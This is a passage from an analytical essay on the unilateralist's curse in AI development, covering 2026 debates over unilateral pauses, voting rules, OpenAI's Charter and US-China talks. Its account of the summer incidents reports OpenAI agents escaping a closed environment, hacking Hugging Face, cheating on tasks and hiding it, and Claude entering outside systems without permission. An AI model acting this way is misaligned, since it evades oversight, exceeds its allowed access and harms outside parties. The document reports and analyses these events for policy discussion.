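Some critics think the earlier plans were mistaken from the start. Wei Dai, who had debated the subject with Yudkowsky for years, argued in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) against MIRI's plan of about 2013 to build a world-altering AI that would be friendly to humanity. He expected its defenders to say that nobody could have known then how hard alignment would be. According to one commenter on the post, the case for the plan was that it was very bad but every alternative was worse. MIRI later favoured a treaty for the same reason, once its opinion of the alternatives had changed.

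By 2025 Yudkowsky was treating an international halt as the only goal that mattered. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* quotes him as saying he would call his new book with Nate Soares a success only if it contributed to an effective treaty shutting AI down. MIRI's *Summary* (April 2026) says the most viable way to avoid catastrophe is to build the ability to shut AI down and then halt its development.

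The plan still relies on force, but states would use it together, under laws that everyone could know in advance. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky argues that stopping a single company would achieve nothing because others would buy its chips and hire its researchers, and he rejects violence by individuals as wrong and useless. In 2022 he had pressed Critch on what would happen to countries that refused to cooperate. He now answers that states should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre with conventional weapons if diplomacy failed.

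Yudkowsky was no less afraid than before of what would happen by default, but he and MIRI had lost hope that anyone could make a powerful enough AI system safe in time to use it against that danger. A developer that still trusts its own system can therefore accept most of what they say about the default risk and come to the opposite conclusion about acting alone.

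## The 2026 dispute over pausing alone or keeping the lead

In September 2026 the heads of several rival AI companies publicly agreed that AI was advancing too fast, but each wanted the others to slow down too. Over the next three months, writers on AI safety argued about whether a worried developer whose rivals carried on should stop alone and urge everyone else to follow, or stay ahead and use its lead to make AI safer.

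### The September calls for restraint

The first calls came from employees of frontier AI companies, more than 1,000 of whom had by early August signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when developers build AIs above a given level of ability, either in one country or worldwide.

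Anthropic's chief executive made a similar appeal on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed with him the same day, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Seven months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause if its models advanced faster than safety research.

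Several incidents had caused alarm. During the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, the agents were trying to cheat on their assigned tasks and concealed what they were doing. Claude had also entered real outside systems without permission four times during security tests, according to 华尔街见闻's Chinese-language report *“裁判”不想给阿莫迪吹暂停*. In the week of Amodei's essay, Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, echoed him.

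In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, compares Anthropic and OpenAI's position to a prisoner's dilemma because neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, although Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale.

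A single refusal can block a slowdown that needs everyone's consent, as in the reverse form of the curse. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dissented two days before Amodei's essay appeared. Mark Zuckerberg, head of Meta, refused to join, citing liability and competition. *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026) reports that plaintiffs in an antitrust suit against four of his rivals now make the same argument. If Zuckerberg's reasons were mainly legal, his refusal is weak evidence of how dangerous he thinks AI is.

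The companies also lacked public trust, as did the safety advocates who come from inside the industry, according to Olson (2026) in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*. It was unclear what the companies had agreed to do. In mid-November Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, still thought nobody knew what pacing meant or how to carry it out.

### Alexander's first choice and his fallback

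Scott Alexander, a blogger who had joined the argument about pivotal acts in 2022, published an essay on 31 October about what to do if the race continues. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) groups the possible plans into two kinds.

Alexander's first choice, which he calls Plan A, is a global pause that would ideally last for decades. Researchers could use the time to study alignment or find ways to raise human intelligence, or governments could try to extend the pause indefinitely. He had defended such a pause before. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue on his blog, a supporter keeps explaining that he means a pause that includes China, while his opponent keeps objecting to one that doesn't.

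Plan C is Alexander's fallback if nobody achieves a global pause in time. The companies that take alignment seriously would pause together for as long as they were jointly ahead of the leading company that does not, and use that time for alignment research. They would save the pause for the end so that they could do this research with AIs just short of superintelligence. Just before the other company caught up, they would release a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, as an emergency deployment, hoping it was aligned. Alexander calls this plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one if nobody can stop the race.

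SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness") is Alexander's name for the view that this is the only ethical course, with no plan for what happens if others keep racing. On this view, a company should stop regardless of what its rivals do. Its employees should resign, even if they work on alignment or think their company is better than its competitors. A country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if it expects other countries to continue. Alexander's main objection is that SURA gives up the fallback for a tiny increase, or none, in the chance of a global pause.

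### When the most careful company stops

Suppose five companies are equally likely to build superintelligence first, and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50%, depending on which one does. The overall risk is then 30%. If the safest company stops and the others carry on, the risk rises to 35%. It rises to 40% if the next safest also stops, and to 50% if only the most dangerous company is left. It falls to zero only when that company stops too. If careful companies are the easiest to persuade, a campaign for stopping could therefore increase the risk with each company it persuades except the last.

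The discussion of *AI pause will likely backfire*, an older Effective Altruism Forum post, includes a similar argument that pausing alone gives the least responsible actors an advantage. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) expects another harm, that companies would take more risks if the leading ones paused now and the others caught up. He argues that a company needs a lead to take precautions such as extra monitoring and delays, because these use time and resources. The technology company Mechanize sponsored Decker's post, though he says his views are independent of the company.

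The example assumes that a company's departure does not slow the others. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing AI development in the United States would also slow it in China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. In the example, the safest company's departure lowers the overall risk if it gives the other four enough time to cut theirs from 35% to below 30%.

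Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied to Alexander on 2 November in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He puts the burden of proof on anyone who keeps building something that might kill everyone. He agrees that a global pause probably won't happen and that much of humanity's chance of survival depends on the fallback, which he considers Alexander's strongest point. But he expects reasonable forms of stopping and speaking out to also help the fallback, though extreme forms could harm it.

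According to Mowshowitz, Alexander thinks SURA makes sense only for people who hold some combination of four beliefs: that alignment is nearly hopeless, at least during a race; that racing is wrong in itself; that racing uses up valuable time; and that resignations help raise awareness and bring about a pause. Mowshowitz considers all four important but thinks disproving them would not settle the question, because there are other arguments for stopping.

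The events of September offer some evidence about the effect of resignations. Coxon's warning drew attention after he had left Anthropic. But Hubinger gave a similar warning while still working there, and the hack of Hugging Face would have caused alarm anyway, so it is hard to tell how much difference Coxon's departure made.

If Alexander is right that a lone halt can raise the risk, the unilateralist's curse applies to stopping as well as to racing. Any company can stop on its own estimate, and the one that most overestimates the benefits of stopping is likely to stop first. But a mistaken halt is easier to reverse than a mistaken release, because a company that has stopped can start again, although it will have lost time and perhaps investors, while a superintelligence may be impossible to recall. The company that stops also bears much of the cost itself, through lost sales and a lower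 share price, whereas most of the harm from releasing a dangerous system falls on people who had no say.

### How a conditional pause works

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argued on 3 November that Alexander had attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a version in which one company stops first but does not stay stopped if nobody joins it. It would work like this:

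1. A leading company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs. It may also stop smaller experiments aimed at making models more capable.
2. The company defines the pause to fit its own teams and projects, which is much easier than first agreeing on a definition with its rivals. It offers to work with other companies and countries to strengthen the definition over time.
3. It moves the affected employees to alignment research and products instead of dismissing them.
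4. It watches whether its pause leads others to pause.
5. If it does not, the company resumes training.

The last step limits what the company can lose. Let s be the chance that others join, G the amount by which a joint pause would lower the risk of catastrophe, and L the amount by which a failed pause would raise it. Pausing is worthwhile if

s × G > (1 − s) × L

Suppose a joint pause would lower the risk by 20 percentage points. If a company paused and nobody joined, never resuming would raise the risk by 10 points, while resuming promptly would raise it by only 2. The company may also misjudge whether others have joined. Resuming when they have would end the joint pause and lose its benefit, while staying paused when they haven't would raise the risk by the full 10 points.

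| Type of pause | Average benefit if others join | Average harm if they don't | Chance of others joining needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | 20 | 10 | 33% |
| Conditional, company always judges correctly | 20 | 2 | 9% |
| Conditional, company right 80% of the time | 16 | 3.6 | 18% |
| Conditional, company right half the time | 10 | 6 | 38% |

A paused company would clearly have reason to resume if a rival announced that it would keep training or released a much stronger model. Silence is harder to interpret. Suppose a rival says it has paused, and the company thinks there is a 50% chance that this is true. Three months then pass without a new model from the rival. This was certain if the rival had paused, but perhaps 70% likely even if it was still training, so the chance that it has paused rises only to 59%.

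A rival that wants to catch up also has a reason to mislead the leader, because it benefits while the leader stays paused. It may prolong negotiations without stopping its own work. A rival that does slow down may only be short of computing power, and might speed up again as soon as it had more.

Irving doubts that companies would handle a conditional pause well, because it requires them to act on "ambiguous, game-theoretically-informed evidence", which he thinks they tend not to do. A company would have to infer its rivals' intentions from their behaviour, knowing that the rivals might be trying to influence its decision. Many of the bidders and voters in the laboratory experiments failed at a simpler version of this task, in which nobody was trying to deceive them.

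For this reason, Irving rejects what he takes to be Alexander's view, that getting companies to agree to a conditional pause must be easier than getting them simply to pause. If each company promises to stop only once others have stopped, they can all keep waiting for one another while the evidence remains unclear, even though the promise may seem a smaller request. Irving defends a version in which one company has already stopped, so unclear evidence is more likely to prolong its pause than to prevent one.

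A pause that lasts too long also does harm. But in the example, a conditional pause needs a lower chance of success than an unconditional one if the company judges its rivals correctly more than about 56% of the time. Irving's doubts are a reason to decide in advance what would count as joining. They weaken the case for the condition only if the company's judgments are little better than guesses.

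If others do join the pause, the companies still have to decide when to resume. Decker argues that nobody will ever know for certain that they have solved alignment, so a pause would be permanent. This would be true of a pause that waited for proof, but companies could instead agree to resume on a set date or at a level of safety short of certainty.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) proposes a similar sequence for the United States. The country would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume only if the talks failed and China's government seemed determined to race, and it would then go as slowly as it could without losing. US leaders would have to judge China's intentions from the same kind of ambiguous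 evidence.

Lifland was responding to a second essay by Amodei, published on 30 November, in which Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that developers can build it safely, though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also proposed a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself and described steps Anthropic would take voluntarily, as Mowshowitz (2026) outlines in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

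Lifland reads the essay as implying that a slowdown within the United States could make the risk very small. He thinks reducing the risk that far would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. If a year or two of extra research were enough, an American slowdown might provide the time, but if much more is needed, China would have to slow down as well.

### How long a joint lead would last

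The joint pause in Alexander's fallback would include only the companies that take alignment seriously, so Huang and Zuckerberg could not veto it. But the companies left out would determine how long the pause could last.

Any member could also end the pause early. Suppose resuming would be a mistake, and each member independently has a 13% chance of thinking otherwise, about the same as each laboratory's chance of deploying in the ten-laboratory case. The chance that at least one would resume is 24% with two members and 43% with four. The company that resumed would tend to be the one least worried about its own system, and the others might then feel they had to resume too.

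The fallback is also vulnerable to the member most worried about outsiders. The companies have to judge when their lead is about to run out, but they can only estimate how fast outsiders are progressing. Suppose three companies have a joint lead of six months. Their estimates of the lead are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of two months. On average, the lowest of the three estimates will be 1.7 months too low, so the most worried company will want to release its system after 4.3 months.

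With a shorter lead and errors of the same size, at least one of the three companies would be more likely to think the lead had already gone. The chance would be 40% with a two-month lead and 67% with a one-month lead.

In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's behaviour that it is following a plan much like Alexander's fallback, in which it races to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pauses to spend its lead on alignment, and finally gambles on a pivotal act. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. CA23 also lists points in the strategy's favour, including that it is one of very few fully worked-out plans for making humanity safe in the long run, and that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

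A longer lead would give the companies more time for safety research. But to gain one, they would have to slow their rivals down or build dangerous systems faster.

### Racing by people who trust themselves

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected to this part of the plan on 28 November. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026), he compares Alexander's fallback with an American entrepreneur's openly nationalist case for winning the AI race. He finds Alexander's version wise and carefully considered in tone, but thinks the two amount to the same thing in practice. He says both reason that "Powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good guys", and that the good guys should therefore build it before the bad guys do.

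Buterin bases his criticism on Alexander's earlier writing. Alexander had called reasoned debate an asymmetric weapon, because it works better for people who are right, and violence a symmetric one, because it works equally well for everyone. Buterin thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, and that the fallback would make it worse. He also argues that in an ordinary conflict both sides may have good reason to believe they are right, so trying to defeat the other side completely can be disastrous. In his view, AI circles in the San Francisco Bay Area have come to favour small coalitions over large ones.

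The model of the curse supports part of this criticism. A company that wrongly thinks it is the most careful will find Alexander's fallback just as convincing as a company that really is. The saviour premium gives both an extra reason to deploy first, and it tends to be largest for the most overconfident. But Alexander's plan depends on a real difference between companies. If some would spend a lead on safety and others would not, it matters which is ahead, even if all claim to be careful.

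Alexander replied that he too favours asymmetric weapons and bargains that benefit everyone. His first choice was a pause agreed by everyone, including governments, and his second was a pause among the companies most serious about alignment. He accepted that those companies might fail to agree, but said people should not then press the better side to surrender. He supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils and would not ask their candidates to drop out and let the Republicans win. He also would not ask Ukraine to surrender because war is evil, or ask one country to give up all its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. He admitted that none of these analogies was perfect.

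On 3 December Ben Pace quoted this reply and offered his own analogies in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026). In one, drug cartels in Mexico are arming themselves to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens is arming to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that has stopped one of these groups should reward the other or arrest its members too. In another, a country stockpiles enough nuclear weapons to cause human extinction so that it can seize power before a rival with the same plan.

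Unlike most of Alexander's analogies, Pace's reflect the fact that the better side is creating the same danger as the worse one. Running for election does not threaten everyone's life. Nuclear weapons do, but a country can keep them for decades as a deterrent without using them, whereas Alexander's fallback ends with the release of a superintelligence.

However, Pace's first two analogies include a government that could stop both groups. Alexander's first choice is a global pause, so if anyone could stop every AI company, he would want them to do it. He and Pace disagree about what to do when nobody can stop every company.

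In Pace's final analogy, which has no such government, someone works for an AI safety company whose competitor is building a doomsday device. The company decides to build one too, because its people are more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety. Pace asks whether the employee should stay, or quit and condemn both companies. The answer depends partly on how much safer the company really is, and the competitor's employees may be just as sure that theirs is the safer one.

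## Rules for deferring and deciding together

If two companies are each sure that theirs is the safer one, neither can settle the matter by rechecking its own judgement. They need a way of deciding that doesn't depend on which is more confident. Bostrom and colleagues propose a general rule for such situations, the principle of conformity. Under this principle, an actor who could start or block something alone should become less ready to do so, by enough that the group is no longer expected to act, or to block, too often. The principle is meant for people trying to serve the common good, and there are several ways to follow it.

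### Ways to conform

The actors could begin by sharing their evidence and reasoning. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people cannot disagree if they start from the same assumptions and all know one another's conclusions. But real people start from different assumptions and often still disagree after a full briefing. Sometimes the actors can't share at all, because they don't know who else is able to act. If the dispute is about whether to release dangerous information, sharing that information may cause the harm they fear.

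An actor who cannot reach the others can demand a higher estimate of the action's value before acting, as a careful bidder does, but few people could calculate how much higher. Bostrom and colleagues therefore also suggest rules under which actors keep their own opinions but let the group decide what to do. They summarize this approach as "comply in action, defy in thought". A laboratory convinced that deployment would save the world could keep arguing for it and gathering evidence, but would not deploy until the rule allowed it.

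One such rule lets the tallest person able to take the step decide for everyone. This removes the curse because height is unrelated to opinion, so the person deciding is as likely to underrate the step as to overrate it. But nobody corrects the tallest person's mistakes, and few groups would accept the rule. A majority vote is easier to accept and also protects the group from extreme opinions.

Bostrom and colleagues compared several rules in a model with five actors. A majority vote came close to the best possible result, and letting the tallest actor decide did nearly as well as having everyone use the ideal threshold. The table applies their assumptions to a harmful step with a true value of −1 and a beneficial step with a true value of +1.

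| Rule | Harmful step taken | Beneficial step taken | Communication needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own estimate | 58% | Above 99% | None |
| Tallest decides | 16% | 84% | None, if all know who is tallest |
| Each waits for an estimate above 1.13 | 8% | 95% | None, if all know how many can act and use the same threshold |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% | All vote and learn the result |
| All act on the average estimate | 1% | 99% | All share what they know |

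One of two other rules that Bostrom and colleagues did not score is an imagined vote, in which an actor goes ahead only if it thinks most of those able to act would approve. If everyone predicts the others' opinions correctly, this works as well as a real vote. But in the five-actor model, an actor whose only evidence is its own favourable estimate should expect most of the others to have favourable estimates too, so it would act as it would have without the rule. An imagined vote helps only if the actor has some other reason to think it is unusually optimistic.

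The other rule is to follow existing laws and customs that discourage people from acting alone. In the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for such dangers and seek outside advice, though no law required it. Deferring to national law works less well when an action affects the whole world. The country that thinks most highly of the action is the most likely to permit it, so the curse recurs among countries.

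### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

Biologists tried deciding together after they learned to combine genetic material from different organisms. Some feared that the resulting recombinant DNA could produce dangerous microbes. In mid-1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop such research until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until February 1975, when participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the research.

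The scientists decided by consensus rather than by a formal vote of everyone able to do the work. Any laboratory could have carried on, and at first little but the disapproval of colleagues discouraged it. Enforcement came in 1976, when the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines that researchers had to follow to receive its funding. Companies using their own money did not have to comply.

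Szilard had failed to organise something similar to the biologists' moratorium in 1939. His plan had no end date, and the French physicists thought only two refugees were behind it. The biologists' moratorium had the support of well-known researchers and a meeting at which it could end. Each laboratory gave up some months of work, but its competitors did too, so nobody had to sacrifice a career to comply.

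AI companies would find this harder. They have billions of dollars at stake and no common funder that could make them comply. The biologists also had no reason to think that waiting was dangerous, whereas a developer considering an emergency deployment believes that a rival is about to cause a catastrophe. It would agree to wait for a conference only if it trusted the rival to wait too.

### Who gets a vote

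Most of the people who made the decisions at Asilomar did this kind of research or similar work, although an accident could have harmed anyone. Bostrom and colleagues do not settle who should vote in such cases. The people able to take the step are fairly easy to identify, but they may be a biased group, because people who thought the step dangerous may never have developed the means to take it. A vote among AI companies, for example, would leave out everyone who chose not to found one for fear of making the danger worse.

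A group may also have reason to exclude some of those who could act from its vote. Suppose five nations can cool the planet. Four agree to be bound by a majority vote, and the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that it may be unfair to let the fifth nation influence the others when it won't accept the same sacrifice, and that excluding it might encourage nations to defer.

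In the five-actor model, an agreement among four would still lower the chance of a harmful step from 58% to 17%. Counting the fifth nation's vote would not change this result. If the fifth nation favours the step, it will act anyway, and if it doesn't, three of the other four must be in favour under either rule. Excluding its vote would therefore not be much of a punishment. The four bear an unfair burden, but they are much safer than if nobody deferred.

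### Does history favour conformity?

Bostrom and colleagues doubt that history would have gone better if people had followed the principle of conformity. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study showing how badly the United States was doing in Vietnam. Most of the others with access to the study presumably thought leaking it would do more harm than good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would not have leaked it.

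They reply that people may remember the times when acting alone turned out well and forget the more numerous failures. They also suggest that a broader electorate, including people outside the government, might have voted for the leak. And even if acting alone has done more good than harm, this may be because people used to defer too much for other reasons, so the curse brought them closer to the right balance.

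In *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, Hornbein treats their doubt as a concession. He points out that the 2013 version of the paper also discussed Galileo, who might have had to obey the Catholic Church and stop arguing that the Earth goes round the Sun if he had followed this principle. Hornbein thinks a general principle of conformity would slow progress everywhere, and that people who want to prevent something should explain what harm it would do.

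One of his examples, Stanislav Petrov, supports a narrower conclusion. In 1983 Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged that a warning of American missiles was false. He trusted his own judgement over the warning system, but he used it to avoid a drastic step. Galileo's case was about what a person may believe and say, and both would be allowed under the slogan "defy in thought". But telling others can itself be the disputed act, as it was for Ellsberg.

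A commenter on Hornbein's post argues that if most people take their opinion from the same authority, their agreement may count for little more than one judgement, and a smaller group of independent thinkers who agree may be better evidence. Pressure to conform would discourage the independent thinking that makes a vote useful. The commenter's solution is "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which is close to what Bostrom and colleagues recommend. Another commenter notes that the curse assumes everyone is acting for the common good, and that many who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers exposed. Their silence was therefore weak evidence that the leak was wrong.

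Armstrong accepts the theory but thinks existing institutions usually deal with the problem. He finds it very unlikely that one city would start cooling the planet over the world's objections, because countries have learned to handle such matters through long negotiations. They also share information and estimates in those negotiations. An inventor can pursue an idea that most people think worthless, because society has ways of dealing with the failures.

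He makes exceptions for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and thinks future AI falls under all three. In the 1920s governments had no effective way to catch pollution, so nothing stopped the spread of leaded petrol. Scientists who made flu viruses more dangerous defended their work by citing the usual safety reviews, which were done partly by colleagues with similar priorities. Nobody had designed those reviews for a tiny chance of an enormous disaster.

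AI is more regulated now than when Armstrong wrote in 2016, but the rules still don't fully cover emergency deployments. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group campaigning to hold OpenAI to its charitable mission, OpenAI published a safety framework in May 2026 to comply with a California law and with European rules. Breaking it can lead to penalties in California. But this framework is weaker than OpenAI's voluntary one, because it omits the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches critical capabilities and applies largely to models released outside the company. A developer making an emergency deployment might never release its system to the public.

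### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. It feared that the last stage before AGI would become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". The typical condition for assisting the other project was a better-than-even chance that it would succeed within two years (Euronews, 2026).

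If every developer made such a promise and kept it, this would be a version of "the tallest decides" in which the developer nearest to AGI decides. In the ten-laboratory case, the chance of a harmful deployment would fall from 76% to 13%. However, a developer may be in the lead because it has taken fewer precautions. The Charter deals with this by requiring the other project to be safety-conscious, but OpenAI decides whether it is. A developer that underrates its rivals' safety would never find one that qualified, and it would also have the largest saviour premium.

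The promise still exists, but OpenAI has put little emphasis on it. When the company changed its legal structure in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware required the new corporation to adopt the Charter as its guiding principles. An attorney in the Delaware office called this "one of the key concessions that we got". However, the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain pointed out that the promise does not legally bind the corporation because it is not in the certificate of incorporation. The attorneys general might act if OpenAI abandoned the Charter altogether, but they would find it harder to show that a particular rival was so safe and so close to AGI that the promise required OpenAI to stop.

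In April 2026 OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new statement of its aims. Euronews reported that the statement does not mention stepping aside. In September Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stands by its promise to step aside and to describe how it is preparing to keep it.

OpenAI also has a committee that can stop a release. It belongs to the nonprofit that oversees the company. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the 2026 trial that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and met no resistance. A second group with a veto makes a mistaken deployment less likely if its errors differ from the company's. But the members serve part-time, and as of September every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The members may rely largely on the company for information and share its opinion of its rivals.

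### A ban until scientists and the public agree

Another proposal would take the decision away from developers. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, as well as "strong public buy-in". In effect, scientists and the public would both have a vote, including people who would never build such a system. The statement does not explain how to measure either condition, and governments would have to write the ban into law before anyone could enforce it.

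A broad consensus takes more than a majority, so requiring one would block some good deployments along with the bad ones. The ten-laboratory case gives a rough idea of how much would be lost. Suppose again that deployment would either raise or lower the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, and that ten judges are as accurate as the laboratories. The table also includes a case in which deployment is harmful but all ten judges overrate it by 25 points for the same reason, on top of their separate errors.

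| Votes needed | Harmful deployment approved, independent errors | Harmful deployment approved, all overrate it by 25 points | Beneficial deployment blocked, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 76% | Above 99% | Below 1% |
| 6 of 10 | Below 1% | 66% | Below 1% |
| 8 of 10 | Below 1% | 18% | 14% |
| 10 of 10 | Below 1% | 1% | 76% |

If the judges' errors are independent, a simple majority is enough, and requiring eight votes only blocks more good deployments. If the judges share a large error, a majority will usually approve a harmful deployment, while requiring eight votes will usually stop it. The reason to require a consensus is therefore the risk of shared error, which an ordinary vote cannot remove.

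A more varied group of judges would also help. Bostrom and colleagues say that voting tends to reduce bias if the voters' biases are at least partly independent. Scientists outside the industry have less money and pride invested in its systems than developers do, and the public has different interests from both. Most members of the public know too little to judge a safety test, but they can decide how much risk they are willing to accept.

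Enforcing a ban would be much harder than agreeing on its wording. A company could move to a country that had not adopted the ban, and the country with the most optimistic government would be most likely to let it in. MIRI therefore wants a treaty, and Yudkowsky wants states to back it with force. But a state could secretly break the treaty or leave it, and a state with an exaggerated fear that others were doing so might attack a harmless data centre.

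OpenAI accepts part of the statement's principle. Its *AI progress and recommendations* says that nobody should deploy a superintelligence they cannot reliably align and control, and that the leading laboratories should agree on shared safety principles. *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, went further and proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The effect of such rules depends on who judges whether a system meets the standard. If each developer judges its own system, the most overconfident developer will still be the first to approve one.

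### Agreements before deployment, and a single project

Rivals could also agree on the terms of deployment before any of them has a system ready. They would have to decide which safety tests a system must pass and what its owner may use it for, since a state may fear a rival's intentions even if the rival's AI works perfectly. Each party could cheat by training a system in a hidden data centre. To detect this, the others could track the supply of chips and inspect large computing sites. The parties could also install hardware locks that block large training runs until all parties approve.

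Such a lock gives each party a veto. If two laboratories from the worked case can each deploy alone, a harmful deployment has a 25% chance of going ahead. If both have to approve, this falls to 2%, but the chance that they block a beneficial deployment rises from 2% to 25%. With more parties, vetoes would block more good deployments, so a large agreement would need some form of voting.

A single joint project would reduce the number of capable actors to one. States already share expensive scientific projects, such as the CERN physics laboratory. In the ten-laboratory case, if deployment was harmful, a joint project with one ordinary judge in charge would deploy 13% of the time, compared with 76% for ten separate laboratories. If all ten laboratories voted on the decision, and their errors were independent, the project would deploy less than 1% of the time.

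The project is dangerous because whoever controls it may have no rival strong enough to resist them. OpenAI's founders could not agree on which of them to trust with that much power, and governments that distrust each other would find it even harder to agree. In the example, replacing ten laboratories with one judge lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 13 percentage points if deployment is harmful. If the project had more than about a 13% chance of enabling an equally bad seizure of power, the world would be safer with the ten laboratories.

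Members of the project could still defect by running their own secret programmes, and the project's directors could defect by ignoring its members. The members could stop the directors only if they kept some control over the project's chips, electricity or staff. Requiring two or more states to approve each important step would reduce the danger of a takeover, but it would also block more decisions.

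### Restraint between the United States and China

The two leading countries, the United States and China, have so far agreed to talk. After Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported plans for a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The American side called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that the two countries had launched the dialogue.

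In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) points out that the agreement includes no way to verify or enforce it and restrains neither country. She compares it to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other better and so reduce the risk of accidental escalation.

Even talks of this kind could weaken the unilateralist's curse, because fear of rivals is the larger source of error in the ten-laboratory case. If better information halved the laboratories' errors about the default risk and changed nothing else, the chance of at least one harmful deployment would fall from 76% to 43%. This assumes the information is true, but a government that is ahead or secretly racing has reason to mislead the other.

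Opinions differ on whether the US and China could go further. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that they can make the race safer without slowing it. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. Abraham and colleagues' model supports this if the shared danger is great enough and each country thinks the other is likely to be careful.

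Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Agreeing on the warning signs beforehand would make it harder for the more frightened country to treat an ambiguous event as proof of an emergency. But no authority above the two countries exists to apply the brakes. The UN Security Council could not do it, since both countries can veto its resolutions. In September, Altman told the Council that OpenAI would slow down and called for global standards, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*.

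Each country would therefore have to enforce a pact against the other. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, suggests that the United States threaten what he calls throttling, and offer to give it up if China agrees to a deal in which both countries pace their AI development. He argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. A pact that merely froze the American lead would give China a strong reason to break it.

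### Paying for failure and sharing success

Tan doubts that voluntary pauses will work, because they leave each developer with the same reasons to go first. He proposes changing those reasons in two ways. One is to make the developer that deploys first put up a large sum of money beforehand, through a catastrophe bond or an account held by an independent custodian. It would lose the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. (A penalty due only after the end of the world would deter nobody, since no one would be left to collect it.)

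If M is the sum at stake and the winner takes everything, the preemption threshold, the value above which a developer prefers to go first, becomes

(I + (1 − π)M)/π

As before, I is the cost of deployment, π is the probability that the system is safe and D is what each developer loses in a catastrophe. With I at 1, π at 0.6 and D at 5, the threshold is 1.67 without liability. It rises to 3 if the liability, M, is 2 and to 8.33 if M is 10. Tan recommends an M of 2D, or 10 in this case, because the two developers' combined loss in a catastrophe is 2D. With that liability, a developer would go first only if deployment was worthwhile for both of them together. If other people's losses counted too, M would have to be larger.

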